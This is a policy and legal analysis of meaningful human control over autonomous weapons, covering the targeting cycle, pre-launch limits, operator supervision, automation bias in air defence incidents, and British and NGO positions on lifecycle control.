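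Even with greater openness, a review would not cover a particular attack. The ICRC considers it best practice for reviewers to examine a weapon's normal or expected use. They can consider roads with light traffic in general, but not the specific road a commander will choose two years later. Boulanin and colleagues therefore stress the separate duty under Article 82 of Additional Protocol I to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser can ask about the market on Thursday, but to judge the answer, the adviser also needs to know what the trials showed about lorries and which version of the software was tested.

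## Training, mission planning and supervision in use

A legal adviser who asks about Thursday's market is considering a planned attack. The people who plan a mission or watch a weapon in operation know far more about the attack than the weapon's designers or reviewers do, but they can change only what the designers left adjustable.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces usually plan attacks through the targeting cycle. NATO's version for deliberate targeting, which covers attacks planned in advance, has six phases. The commander first states what the operation should achieve. Staff then identify and study possible targets, and specialists work out which weapons would suit them. The commander approves targets and assigns units, which plan their missions and carry them out. Finally, analysts assess the results, and their findings inform the next round. If a target appears unexpectedly, staff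 may have to do most of this in minutes.

The researcher Merel Ekelhof described this cycle to delegates in April 2018, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018). In an article on meaningful human control, Ekelhof objected that the debate usually keeps "a narrow focus on the relationship between the weapon and the operator" during use, and that it assumes people control weapons in present operations. Her criticism supports the British account, because many other people have already shaped the attack by the time an operator acts. In her example of a night air strike, the pilot could not see the compound, but specialists had confirmed what it was.

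However, those specialists had studied one particular compound. For the heat-seeking weapon, the same staff could study a stretch of road and a class of vehicle, but nobody could confirm the individual vehicle it would later strike. The table shows what each person would typically know about such an attack and what they could still change.

| Person | What they know | What they can still change |
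|---|---|---|
| Instructor | How the weapon behaved in trials and exercises | What operators and commanders understand and practise |
| Staff officer drafting rules of engagement | The law, the policy and the general conditions of the campaign | Who may authorise the weapon, where, and against what |
| Targeting staff and legal adviser | Recent intelligence about the enemy and the civilians nearby | Which targets, areas and times they recommend |
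| Commander | The purpose of the operation, the staff's estimates and the weapon's known limits | Whether to use the weapon, and every setting the design leaves open |
| Supervising operator | What the weapon and other sensors report during the attack | Whether the attack continues, if there is time and a working link |
| Analyst | The damage, any data from the weapon and reports from the ground | Nothing about this attack, but possibly the settings, training or design for later ones |

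The commander has the most freedom of choice, and can decide not to use the weapon at all, but depends on other people for most of the facts. The operator may have the most recent information but only one useful command to give.

### Training and rules of engagement

Commanders need to know how a weapon behaves to set sensible limits on it, and operators need to know what normal operation looks like to recognise a fault. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm institute SIPRI and the ICRC, draws on the work of John Hawley, a specialist at the US Army Research Laboratory. Hawley writes that an operator without proper training is just "a warm body at the system's control station". He wants operators to learn how the weapon works, what its limitations are and how it will interact with the place where they use it. He also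 wants them to prepare for the risks of using it in battle and to practise with unusual cases.

Hawley also wants operators to learn from experience when they can trust the machine. This is difficult with a weapon that rarely fails. Suppose it misidentifies one vehicle in 500, and each trainee watches it assess 100 vehicles. About 82% of trainees (0.998¹⁰⁰) would finish the course without seeing a mistake. Instructors could stage failures, but if they staged too many, operators might learn to ignore the machine's good advice.

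Skills also fade without practice, so Boulanin and colleagues call for continuous training. An update to the weapon can make earlier lessons misleading, and Puscas expects systems that keep learning to require additional curricula. Britain has accepted that training matters for control. According to Moyes, its statements to the Group expressed the view that design and operator training must together make a system understandable at a functional level. An operator would need to know which objects a learned target profile tends to confuse, but would not need to follow the calculations inside it.

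Rules of engagement might require a senior commander's approval whenever the weapon would operate within five kilometres of a town. Staff can change such a rule overnight, but they write it for a whole campaign, not a single attack. The commander still has to decide whether a use the rules permit is sensible in a particular attack.

### From the commander's intent to a setting

Commanders state their intent, meaning what an operation should achieve and why, so that subordinates can adapt when circumstances change. Suppose a brigade must keep enemy tanks away from a bridge until its engineers leave, which it expects by noon. The commander sends the heat-seeking weapon to search the approach road until noon. If the engineers leave at ten, soldiers who knew the reason for the attack would ask whether to continue. The weapon has only a road, a target profile and a finishing time, so it would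 keep searching for two more hours. Destroying a tank might then bring little military advantage, so civilian harm that seemed proportionate at dawn could be excessive.

British doctrine once defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could understand intent. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in 2023, Watts quotes a 2017 publication, since withdrawn, that described machines able "to understand higher-level intent". Watts calls this a very high and possibly unattainable technical standard. The standard also drew attention away from weapons that cannot understand intent, which need people to translate it into settings and to notice when the settings no longer match that intent.

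Target approval also changes. An officer approving a strike on a building can look at images of it, evidence of how the enemy uses it and an estimate of the civilian harm. For the heat-seeking weapon, the estimate has to cover everything on the road that might fit the profile during the search, so the officer should see the trial results as well as the intelligence. If the staff have last week's traffic count but nothing from this morning, the officer can ask for new drone images or approve a search of one hour instead of six.

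### The SIPRI and ICRC framework

Boulanin and colleagues argue that the user of an autonomous weapon must be reasonably certain about its effects in the place where it will operate, even without knowing the exact target, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. They identify three kinds of control measure that can make this possible.

The first kind limits the weapon's targets, its area and period of operation, and its effects, and sets the conditions under which it shuts down. The second changes or restricts the environment. Armed forces might use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians away with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones. The third works through human–machine interaction, with someone supervising the weapon and able to intervene.

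Measures of the second kind can fail, as they did with mines. Armies fenced minefields and put up warning signs, but these did not protect civilians well enough, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Excluding civilians is easier at sea or in the air, where a navy can announce a closed zone by radio and track ships and aircraft on radar. In the earlier road example, somebody would have to stop traffic on a road that the enemy probably controls.

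Some of the experts whom SIPRI and the ICRC consulted thought that more capable weapons would need less control from users during an attack, while others thought the law would always require people to make judgements about the particular context. Both groups accepted all three kinds of measure as a minimum. Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to need a combination, with stricter limits of one kind where another is weak. If nobody can supervise a weapon, for example, the limits on targets, area and time have to be tighter.

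They also argue that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile. On another view, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The starting point affects how long the duty to cancel an attack that becomes unlawful applies. On the first view, the duty applies throughout a six-hour search, even if nobody is watching. On the second, there may be only seconds in which to cancel the attack, and the commander's judgement at launch comes before it has started.

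Boulanin and colleagues accept that control depends on a weapon's whole life, but they object to treating the stages as equally important. They say earlier involvement cannot replace control measures at the point of use, because IHL requires judgements about a specific attack. They work backwards from the attack to decide what designers and reviewers must provide, whereas Britain's half-circle chart shows the stages in order without giving any of them priority.

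### Limits set before launch

Prior control consists of limits that people set before they activate a weapon. In its purest form, it requires no human supervision afterwards. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) reports that Anja Dahlmann described this scenario to delegates as "boxed autonomy". In this scenario, people gather all the information and set up all the safeguards beforehand, and the machine follows predefined procedures if it detects a problem.

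Limits on task, area and time make a weapon more predictable, because they reduce the range of situations it can encounter, but they do not necessarily make it more reliable. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A weapon may work perfectly and still surprise its user, because the user did not know what it would encounter.

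If the weapon's design offers a choice of target profiles, the commander can select a narrow one. Boulanin and colleagues consider profiles safest when they cover only objects that are military by nature. They contrast these with a bridge, which is a lawful target only in some circumstances. A planner can also enter a list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, but the list covers only places that somebody has mapped and could miss a field hospital that opened recently.

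A smaller operating area leaves fewer civilian objects for the weapon to encounter, and staff can examine it more closely. The area's shape also matters, because a circle with a radius of two kilometres around a road junction may include a village that a narrow strip along the road would leave out. A mobile weapon also needs a boundary on where it may attack, which can be tighter than the boundary on where it may fly.

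A long search makes the commander's information less useful, because it gives people time to arrive. Someone walking at 4 km/h can cover 24 kilometres in six hours. To know who might reach a given point on foot during a six-hour search, the commander would need to know about everyone within that distance, an area of about 1,800 square kilometres if people could come from any direction. For a one-hour search, the distance is four kilometres and the area about 50 square kilometres. Vehicles move much faster, so even an hour may be too long on a busy road.

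The start time needs a limit as well as the duration. If a commander authorises a one-hour search today for tomorrow night, the information behind that decision will be a day old when the search begins. Minor (2023), in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, a submission for the NGO Article 36, therefore proposes that the weapon's targeting function should operate close enough in time to the human legal judgement for that judgement to remain relevant.

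A commander who expects three tanks can limit the weapon to three engagements. This limits the damage and prevents a weapon with ten munitions from using all of them on an unexpected convoy. It does not ensure that the weapon hits the tanks. If two lorries arrive first and fit the target profile, the weapon may use two of its three strikes on them. The commander also needs to know the effect of each munition, since one large warhead may endanger more people than several small ones.

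The weapon can be set to abort its mission by stopping, returning or destroying itself if it leaves its assigned area, exceeds its time limit or detects a fault. Like other built-in limits, these rules depend on what the weapon can measure. How it aborts also matters, because a weapon that destroys itself above a village could still hurt someone.

These settings give a commander substantial control over the kinds and amount of harm that can occur, but they depend on assumptions that may become false after launch. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone will be enough in most modern combat. They would allow unsupervised use against objects in narrow circumstances, where other measures make the user sufficiently certain that protected people and objects are safe. Where a weapon targets people, they think some human supervision or direct control is likely to be necessary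 in every case, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded at any moment.

### Britain's position on these limits

In 2020 Moyes, of the NGO Article 36, reviewed what Britain had told the Group about limits of this kind. He praised the "useful detail" in Britain's points and thought they could form the basis of an approach many others might support. He found the points scattered through different documents and urged Britain to bring them together. He also thought Britain's repeated insistence that no new law was needed obscured the useful content.

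Moyes also used that content to argue against the British legal position. Britain might believe that existing law requires a commander to set the area and duration of an attack, but other states might not, and Moyes took this lack of a shared interpretation as evidence that existing law was inadequate. Britain could reply that states often disagree about a law without needing to replace it. But if Britain does regard these limits as legally necessary, it would benefit from an agreed text that requires them.

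The 2022 policy did not set out the limits in one place. In an initial reaction, *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign objected that the policy left out human understanding of target profiles and control over duration and area. Article 36, an NGO that helps to run the campaign, published the reaction on its website. The campaign welcomed the government's recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable, but complained that "context appropriate human involvement" could mean "almost anything". It also noted that the policy did not say whether machines might fire automatically on people.

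The two assessments are compatible, because Moyes was reviewing diplomatic statements and the campaigners were responding to a new national policy. The omission does not show that Britain had abandoned the limits. In 2023 Minor credited Britain with further useful work in Geneva, including written proposals on reducing the risk of unintended engagements. But she still found the national position too vague. She asked the government, among other things, whether users should set the number of applications of force in an individual attack, and whether it would be acceptable to use a weapon without knowing what else it might identify as a target.

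For a commander, a statement in Geneva is very different from a rule at home. The ministry's 2024 rules on military AI partly fill the gap, but they mention limits on place and time only as examples, so a project might be able to comply without giving the commander control over both.

### Supervising the weapon

Supervisory control means watching a weapon in operation and being able to intervene or stop it. According to the ICRC's 2019 paper, this requires an operator who is aware of the situation, has enough time to act, and has a means of doing so, such as a radio link or physical controls.

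All three have to be present together. An operator who sees a bus on the screen cannot protect it if the strike is 30 seconds away and the stop command takes a minute to reach the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues report that delays between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. A fast link doesn't help if the operator sees only a symbol marked "vehicle", because the operator then has no independent reason to object. Human approval may then only repeat the machine's calculation, and Boulanin and colleagues warn that a supposedly remote-controlled weapon could in effect be autonomous.

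A weapon may need little supervision while it flies to its search area with its warhead unarmed, but it needs much more once it is armed and looking for targets. The commander has to decide beforehand who will watch it at each stage, and whether that person may stop it without asking permission.

An enemy can stop the operator from intervening by jamming the link, so planners have to choose what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it aborts, the enemy can protect its tanks with a jammer. If it continues, it operates without supervision, and the operator may not know what it does next. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users who expect jamming should rely more heavily on other limits, such as a narrow target profile and a fail-safe. The commander should therefore judge the attack beforehand as if the link might fail immediately.

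Some attacks can happen too fast for people to intervene. Watts gives the example of Phalanx, a gun system that rotates between British naval ships and defends them against missiles. It can reportedly track six targets at once, and in automatic mode it can detect and engage missiles without immediate human supervision. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds, so a crew could hardly assess each target. The crew mainly decides when to switch automatic mode on and off, which is closer to prior control than to supervision in use.

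Large numbers of weapons divide the operators' attention. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to oversee robotic vehicles:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

Here *N*ₕ is the number of people, *N*ᵥ the number of vehicles and *N*ₚ the number of payloads they carry, and the formula adds one person as a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload needs three people, and 50 such vehicles need 101. The formula is only a rule of thumb, and more automation might reduce the work for each person. But a main attraction of using many weapons together is that they need few operators. An army that wanted one person to direct 50 weapons would have to accept that this person could not examine most of their targets.

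In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues wrote that all existing autonomous weapons operated under direct human supervision, although landmines, which they also discuss, are an obvious exception. In 2021, as Watts notes, a UN panel suggested that Kargu-2 munitions in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this.

### Over-reliance and the evidence from air defence

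Even with a clear picture, enough time and a working link, an operator may fail to intervene. People who believe that a system is reliable tend to monitor it less carefully, especially if they have other work to do. Researchers call this automation bias or over-trust. If a system has given many false alarms, people may instead trust it too little and ignore a correct warning. Someone who has had little to do may also be unable to understand the situation quickly enough when they must suddenly take over. The Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre wrote in 2018 that "simply monitoring systems holds people's attention poorly".

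The American Patriot air defence system attacked friendly forces in two incidents in 2003. Boulanin and colleagues attribute the incidents to this third problem, and quote the commander's description of the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew in that position has formal authority all day but needs to use it only in the last minute, when the crew is least ready.

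In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied whether such failures belong to a wider pattern. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems from around the world, then examined human–machine interaction in four systems involved in failures. Their cases are Iran Air Flight 655 (1988), Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (2014), Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (2020) and the Patriot incidents.

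Bode and Watts found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. The remaining human role was "minimal but impossibly complex". Operators had little to do most of the time, but in an emergency they were supposed to understand a fast and complicated system well enough to question it. Bode and Watts argue that human control can then become meaningless even though a person is present. They also think that decades of using these systems have gradually made a smaller human role seem normal, without any government openly deciding that it should be.

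The case studies are good evidence that control can fail in this way, but they cannot show how often it does, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had been involved in failures and there is no count of the occasions when crews intervened successfully. The cases also do not show whether crews with less automation would have made fewer mistakes. The catalogue relies on public sources, such as manufacturers' brochures and news reports, and Watts acknowledged in 2023 that these do not allow firm conclusions about how armed forces use autonomous functions. Such sources are more reliable on what a system could do than on what its operators did. The claim about a changing norm is plausible, but it depends on both kinds of evidence and is less certain than the findings about particular incidents.

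Iran Air Flight 655 also shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a mistake. Puscas mentions over-trust by the crew of the *Vincennes*, whereas Boulanin and colleagues cite the incident as an example of under-trust. Both may be partly right, since a crew can accept one piece of information too readily while ignoring another. But the remedies conflict, because training people to question the machine helps with over-trust and could make under-trust worse.

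Air defence operators may have only seconds to decide, whereas someone watching a road with the heat-seeking weapon may have minutes. But a road usually contains many more civilian objects than the airspace around a warship, and anyone would find it very hard to stay attentive through six quiet hours. The evidence on boredom and misplaced trust therefore seems more relevant to the road than the evidence on speed. All of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, so it does not cover operators of the newest AI systems.

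Bode and Watts draw three conditions for control from their cases: operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses; they must understand the situation; and they must be able to scrutinise the system's recommendations. They should also be able to abort. These conditions are more demanding than the ICRC's, because an operator with plenty of time and a working stop button could still lack the knowledge to question a recommendation. Bode and Watts consider training necessary for meeting them, but not sufficient.

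Boulanin and colleagues recommend giving several people distinct tasks, so that one watches the targets while another watches the surroundings. They also report that people perform better when they take an active part, and suggest that keeping targeting under direct remote control may be preferable where there is time. With the heat-seeking weapon, the operator would then choose each vehicle and the machine would help with the search, so the weapon would no longer be autonomous in the usual sense.

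Outsiders cannot easily check which of these practices Britain follows. Watts notes that the army has ordered Switchblade 300 munitions, whose manufacturer says operators approve each strike and can call it off if a civilian appears. He recommends that the government publish more about how people operate such weapons. The United States has explained to the Group how its crews work with a system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, so some disclosure seems possible without revealing military secrets.

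### Review after use

After an attack, analysts assess what the weapon struck and whether it worked as intended. Boulanin and colleagues include this review in the weapon's lifecycle as a source of lessons, but their control measures cover only design, deployment and use.

A useful review would need a record of the commander's settings, the software version, the sensor data behind each strike, and what the operator saw and did. Without the settings, analysts could not tell whether a lorry was hit because the target profile was too broad or because the commander had chosen a busy road. Analysts who had no record of the operator's screen might blame inattention for a mistake that the display made almost unavoidable.

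Much of this information may be missing when it matters most. A munition that explodes on its target destroys any data it has not transmitted, and jamming can prevent transmission. The attacks that nobody could supervise are therefore likely to leave the poorest records. Analysts may have only an aerial image of a burnt vehicle and need reports from people on the ground to learn who was inside. Failures to strike will also be harder to study than strikes, because a tank the weapon overlooked leaves no wreck.

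A commander who learns of a mistake can shorten the next search within minutes. Staff can amend the rules of engagement in a day, and instructors can add the case to their courses within weeks. Changing the target profile takes longer, because engineers need the data, which may be secret, and someone then has to test and perhaps review the new version. Britain's 2024 submission includes feedback and reporting in the lifecycle, but reports help designers only if they contain enough detail to find the cause of a mistake.

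It is therefore tempting to correct whatever is quickest to change, usually the behaviour of operators and commanders. This seems to have happened in air defence. Bode and Watts report that specialists recognised the problems of passive supervision and that armed forces made some tactical changes to how they operated the systems. They found no fundamental reassessment of whether to keep adding automated functions.

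## Whether spreading control strengthens or weakens control over an attack

Control across a weapon's lifecycle can be understood in two ways. On the complement reading, work at the early stages adds to the judgement of the commander who decides on an attack. For example, designers give the heat-seeking weapon a timer, testers find that it confuses buses with armoured vehicles at dusk, and the commander uses the timer and the test finding to plan a search that ends before sunset. On the substitute reading, enough control at the early stages can make up for little or none later. A ministry might argue that it specified, tested and reviewed the weapon so carefully that the commander need only send it out.

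Both readings fit the same chart of stages and differ only when something is missing. If the commander has no recent count of the traffic on the road, the complement reading requires the attack to wait until somebody gets one, however good the trials were. The substitute reading would allow a good enough trial record to replace the count.

### What the British texts rule out

The clearest British evidence is in the 2022 proposal for a manual, where the United Kingdom wrote that the duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan or decide upon an attack and "cannot be divested onto the system". Placing the duty on these people prevents a ministry from claiming that a designer discharged it years earlier, because a designer does not plan or decide upon an attack. The words about the system would not exclude that claim on their own, since they only stop the duty from passing to a machine.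 In the same paper, the United Kingdom described deploying an autonomous system without regard to what distinction requires as unlawful, which places the fault in the deployment. It also wrote that proportionality needs a "qualitative, subjective and strategic appreciation" of the military advantage and the expected impact, which no weapons trial can supply.

Other British statements support the same conclusion. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* quotes Britain's 2018 promise that people would always control how its weapons operate, which Britain described as "an absolute guarantee" of oversight. Careful design alone would not keep this promise, because it concerns the operation of weapons. In 2024 the United Kingdom also denied that the lifecycle approach shifts command accountability to developers.

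The texts therefore support the reading that control by designers, testers and reviewers complements a commander's control over an attack rather than replacing it. But they do not limit how long before the strike a commander may judge the attack, so a judgement at launch could replace any later one.

Ministers have been vaguer than the papers. In November 2021 Lord Coaker, the opposition's defence spokesperson in the House of Lords, asked whether humans would always be involved in decisions about lethal force. According to Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons*, Baroness Goldie replied that human responsibility for using a system cannot be removed. That answer fits the substitute reading, since somebody can be responsible for a strike that nobody took part in after launch. Two years later a Lords committee recommended meaningful human control at every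 stage of an AI weapon's lifecycle. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* reports that the government said it was already committed to meaningful human control over weapon systems and was researching the most effective forms. The committee's version is stricter, because it would not let a ministry offset weak control in use with strong control in design. Article 36 had warned in an early policy paper that Britain's promise of human control would be "so ambiguous as to be meaningless" without more detail.

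### Why the last person may control little

The case for spreading control starts from how weak the final human decision can be. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that used surveillance data to score tens of thousands of Palestinian men as possible targets. Analysts reportedly spent an average of twenty seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. A parallel system, Gospel, recommended 200 infrastructure targets in under two weeks. Officers might previously have produced fifty in a year, about a hundredth of that rate. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that human rights organisations and a UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, in part through the reported use of Lavender, and that Israel denies this.

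Lavender recommends targets to people, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and formally a person approved each strike. But a reviewer who checks only whether the target is a man cannot correct a mistake about whether he is a fighter. If somebody set a minimum score for recommending a target, that choice would have affected far more people than any single reviewer's decisions did.

Two sources give reason to think the problem will persist. A post on the blog of the ICRC (2018) doubts that people can deliver meaningful control in practice. It cites the limits of human cognition when working with computers, the basis on which algorithms reach their results, and how very quickly such systems act. Training may help with the first, but it cannot give an operator more time. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, similarly describes armed forces that nominally keep human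 approval although there are more targets than any operator can review.

Engineers work under much less pressure. If they find in testing that the target profile also fits ambulances, they can spend a month narrowing it, ask colleagues to check the result and test it again. The correction then helps every later commander, including those who would never have thought about ambulances, and it works even when the operator is barely awake.

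This is a strong reason to want good control early, but a weaker reason to accept less control later, since the armed forces could also have given Lavender's reviewers more time and better information. War on the Rocks also mentions an American strike on a school in the Iran war. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and human oversight failed to catch the error. If that account is right, control failed both early and late. Somebody could have corrected the data months earlier, and a reviewer with a recent photograph might have noticed the school.

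### Wood's defence of control at a distance

Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, goes further in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, with a philosophical argument that "off-the-loop" weapons, which no one can guide or override once they are deployed, can still be under meaningful human control.

Wood begins with an office thermostat. He sets it to 72°F (about 22°C), and it then runs the heating without him. In a more elaborate version, the thermostat measures how warm he feels and learns from experience. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. A colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is coming to a meeting, but the thermostat cannot take that into account. Wood thinks the thermostat is still under his control and the failure is his, because he did not think about the colleague when he could have changed the setting.

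The example challenges the "tracking" condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, under which a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons. Wood replies that the law does not require this of any weapon, and that people must respond to those reasons by choosing what the weapon will do and where. He holds that what matters for control is what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, rather than the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out.

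Wood then shows how this could work with an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. Each limit rules out some outcomes, until the weapon does little except what the commander wants. Wood calls such a weapon an extension of the commander's will.

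Wood is right that control does not have to be simultaneous with the strike. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell, but few people would say that they do not control their guns. In most of his examples, though, the person in control is whoever deploys the weapon and chooses a place, a time and a target profile for a particular operation. The argument therefore supports a commander deciding some time before the strike, but gives much less support to designers taking the commander's place. Wood also thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time, he excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission, and he expects precautions to become more extensive as the gap between release and strike grows.

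His idea of control also leaves out good judgment. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the weapon but is using that control in a criminally negligent way. By that standard, a government could prove that its weapon was under meaningful human control without showing that anyone made a sensible decision about the attack. Roff and Moyes include that decision in their standard, since they require the user to understand the situation. Both sides would condemn the person firing into the air, so part of their disagreement is about what to call control.

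Wood objects more directly to the NGO standard of control over "individual attacks", which he considers a disguised ban. He argues that it would prohibit anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades, and perhaps any weapon that scatters several warheads, because each impact could count as an attack. His argument about missile defence is somewhat persuasive against requiring that someone be able to intervene every time. The one about warheads is weaker, because Roff and Moyes already accept that one attack may include many applications of force, and Wood notes that the legal term "attack" can cover a larger effort.

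He also assumes throughout that governments act in good faith, because no rule would matter to a government that did not. This assumption is fair for asking whether lawful control at a distance is possible, but less helpful for choosing the wording of an international standard. A commander in a hurry, or a ministry that badly needs a weapon, may read a loose standard generously even when acting in good faith.

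### Ten lookalikes or two

An invented example shows what the early and late stages each contribute. Suppose the heat-seeking weapon wrongly matches 1% of the civilian vehicles that resemble its targets, and strikes whatever it matches. Suppose too that its errors are independent, so that a mistake about one vehicle does not make a mistake about the next any more likely. If there are *n* such lookalikes in the search area and the weapon wrongly matches each with probability *p*, it leaves all of them alone with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one wrong engagement is therefore

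1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With ten lookalikes this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the commander shortens the search or moves it to a quieter road, so that the weapon meets only two, the chance falls to about 2%. Design sets the first number, *p*, and testing estimates it. The commander's limits on area and time largely set the second. Other combinations give:

| Chance of wrongly matching each lookalike | Lookalikes in the area | Chance of at least one wrong engagement |
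|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% |
| 1% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 2.0% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 10 | 40% |

For this one risk, the substitute reading is partly right, because a very accurate weapon among 200 lookalikes is as safe as a mediocre one among two. But to match the commander's reduction from ten lookalikes to two, engineers would have to make the weapon five times as accurate. By the rule of three, testers would need about 1,500 trials without an error to support that claim. The commander can shorten the search in a minute, but needs a traffic count to know by how much.

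The last line shows the danger if the vehicles on this road differ from those in the trials. If the true figure here is 5%, the commander would accept a 40% risk, believing it was 10%.

The assumption of independence may also fail. If the ten lookalikes are buses of the same model, the weapon may match all of them or none. In the extreme case, it has a 1% chance of matching all ten and otherwise matches none. The risk of any wrong engagement then falls from about 10% to 1%, but any error involves all ten buses, so the average number of wrong engagements is still 0.1 per search. A commander who had limited the weapon to three strikes would have capped the damage.

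Some risks become clear only when attacks are considered together. A commander may reasonably accept a 2% chance of a wrong engagement in an important attack. If the armed forces carry out a hundred such attacks in a campaign, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is about 87%. The senior officers or ministers who release the weapon for the campaign, rather than any individual commander, decide to accept that larger risk, whether or not anyone shows them the figure. An early touchpoint therefore allows control over a cumulative risk that even perfect judgement in each attack would leave out.

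Neither number covers proportionality. Suppose the weapon correctly finds a tank, but forty refugees are sheltering beside it. Under the formula, this is a success because the weapon engaged its intended target. Whether the strike is lawful depends on the harm to the refugees and on what destroying the tank would achieve, which may be very little if the brigade has already left the bridge the tank was threatening. The formula also gives an empty lorry the same weight as a full bus, and leaves out whether the commander could have used another weapon that put fewer civilians in danger. Somebody would still have to make these judgements even if engineers reduced *p* to zero.

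### The "wider loop"

These judgements depend on circumstances that change, so even a good decision can be out of date by the time of the strike. The Dutch government's "wider loop" approach has this problem because it holds that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. The "loop" is the cycle of decisions that leads to a strike, and widening it lets the planners count as people in the loop.

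Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that spreading control can work, within limits, for deliberate targeting, where people know in advance that a military objective exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. They find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, in which a weapon pursues targets that turn up. They are most worried about loitering weapons, because the conditions that justified activation can change quickly while the weapon searches. A state owes civilians a duty of care, but once it has sent out a weapon that nobody can influence, it has no one who can act on that duty. Amoroso and Tamburrini also cite a 2019 ICRC statement that the idea of control in the wider loop does not adequately capture what IHL requires.

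The Dutch view is far from the most extreme form of the substitute reading, since it relies on commanders who are planning an actual operation. That makes the criticism more serious for Britain, whose texts seem to permit the same thing. Britain would have a good answer if it said that a commander must keep the search short enough for the original judgement to remain sound, but its papers for the Group set no such limit.

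A further objection is that if a government can show a weapon was under control by listing the people who worked on it, every weapon will pass. Every weapon that reaches the armed forces, including a landmine or a torpedo, has had a budget, designers, trials and some sort of training course. Britain does say that human involvement must result in meaningful human control, but that helps only if someone checks the result for a particular attack. This would mean asking, for each touchpoint, whether a different decision there would have changed the attack, and whether the person deciding knew enough to see a reason to decide differently.

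Amoroso and Tamburrini propose an alternative that keeps the British idea that context matters but leaves officials less to decide. They think human control must act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. They doubt that a single formula can secure all this for every weapon, so they suggest internationally agreed "if-then" rules. These would set the human role according to the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels.

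By default, a person would have to select the target, or choose among targets that a program suggests. States could agree on exceptions:

- A person's approval would be enough if planners had already chosen the target, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It would also be enough in places such as deserts or the high seas, once a person has confirmed that no civilians are there.
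- Supervision with a power of veto might be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome against rockets, and the German MANTIS.
- Loitering, learning and swarming would always count in favour of more human control.
- A weapon that attacks with no human involvement after activation would never be acceptable.

Under these rules, a person would have to choose each vehicle that the heat-seeking weapon strikes on a public road, because the weapon loiters, looks for targets that nobody has identified, and operates among civilians. In an empty desert, it might be enough for a person to approve each strike. The rules would prohibit the six-hour unwatched search everywhere.

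A government could not satisfy such rules merely by declaring its arrangements appropriate, which the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign feared the British standard would allow. But the last rule seems close to the uniform formula that Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted to avoid. A weapon that searches a desert for an hour, just after a drone has surveyed it, could endanger fewer people than a strike near a town that a person approves in a hurry. The prohibition may add little as a fail-safe in the desert, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would have to defend it mainly by arguing that a person must make the decision.

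Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme also depends heavily on early work. An operator who approves strikes every twenty seconds satisfies the approval rule on paper. To prevent this, they want operators trained in the weapon's limits, and designs that give operators information they can understand and the reasons for the machine's suggestions. They deny that training and design are a "panacea", and their outline of a treaty has separate sections for training, control by design and control in use. A state would have duties under each heading, so excellent design would not excuse it from the rules on use. This is the complement reading in legal form, and it seems the better way to combine the stages. Early work better informs the later judgement and limits the damage if that judgement is poor, but it cannot take account of the facts of a particular attack.

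### A strike that nobody approves

The lifecycle account is hardest to defend when no one approves the strike. In May 2026 Al Carns, then the British armed forces minister, suggested that the armed forces should have this option. The Financial Times interviewed him after a drone industry summit in Riga for *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. The Canary's *Carns calls drones “most effective killing weapon”* (2026) dates the summit to 27 May, and UK Defence Journal's *Carns warns NATO must rewire for drone war at Riga summit* independently confirms that he spoke there. His remarks about human approval, however, seem to come only from that interview, which Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) repeated.

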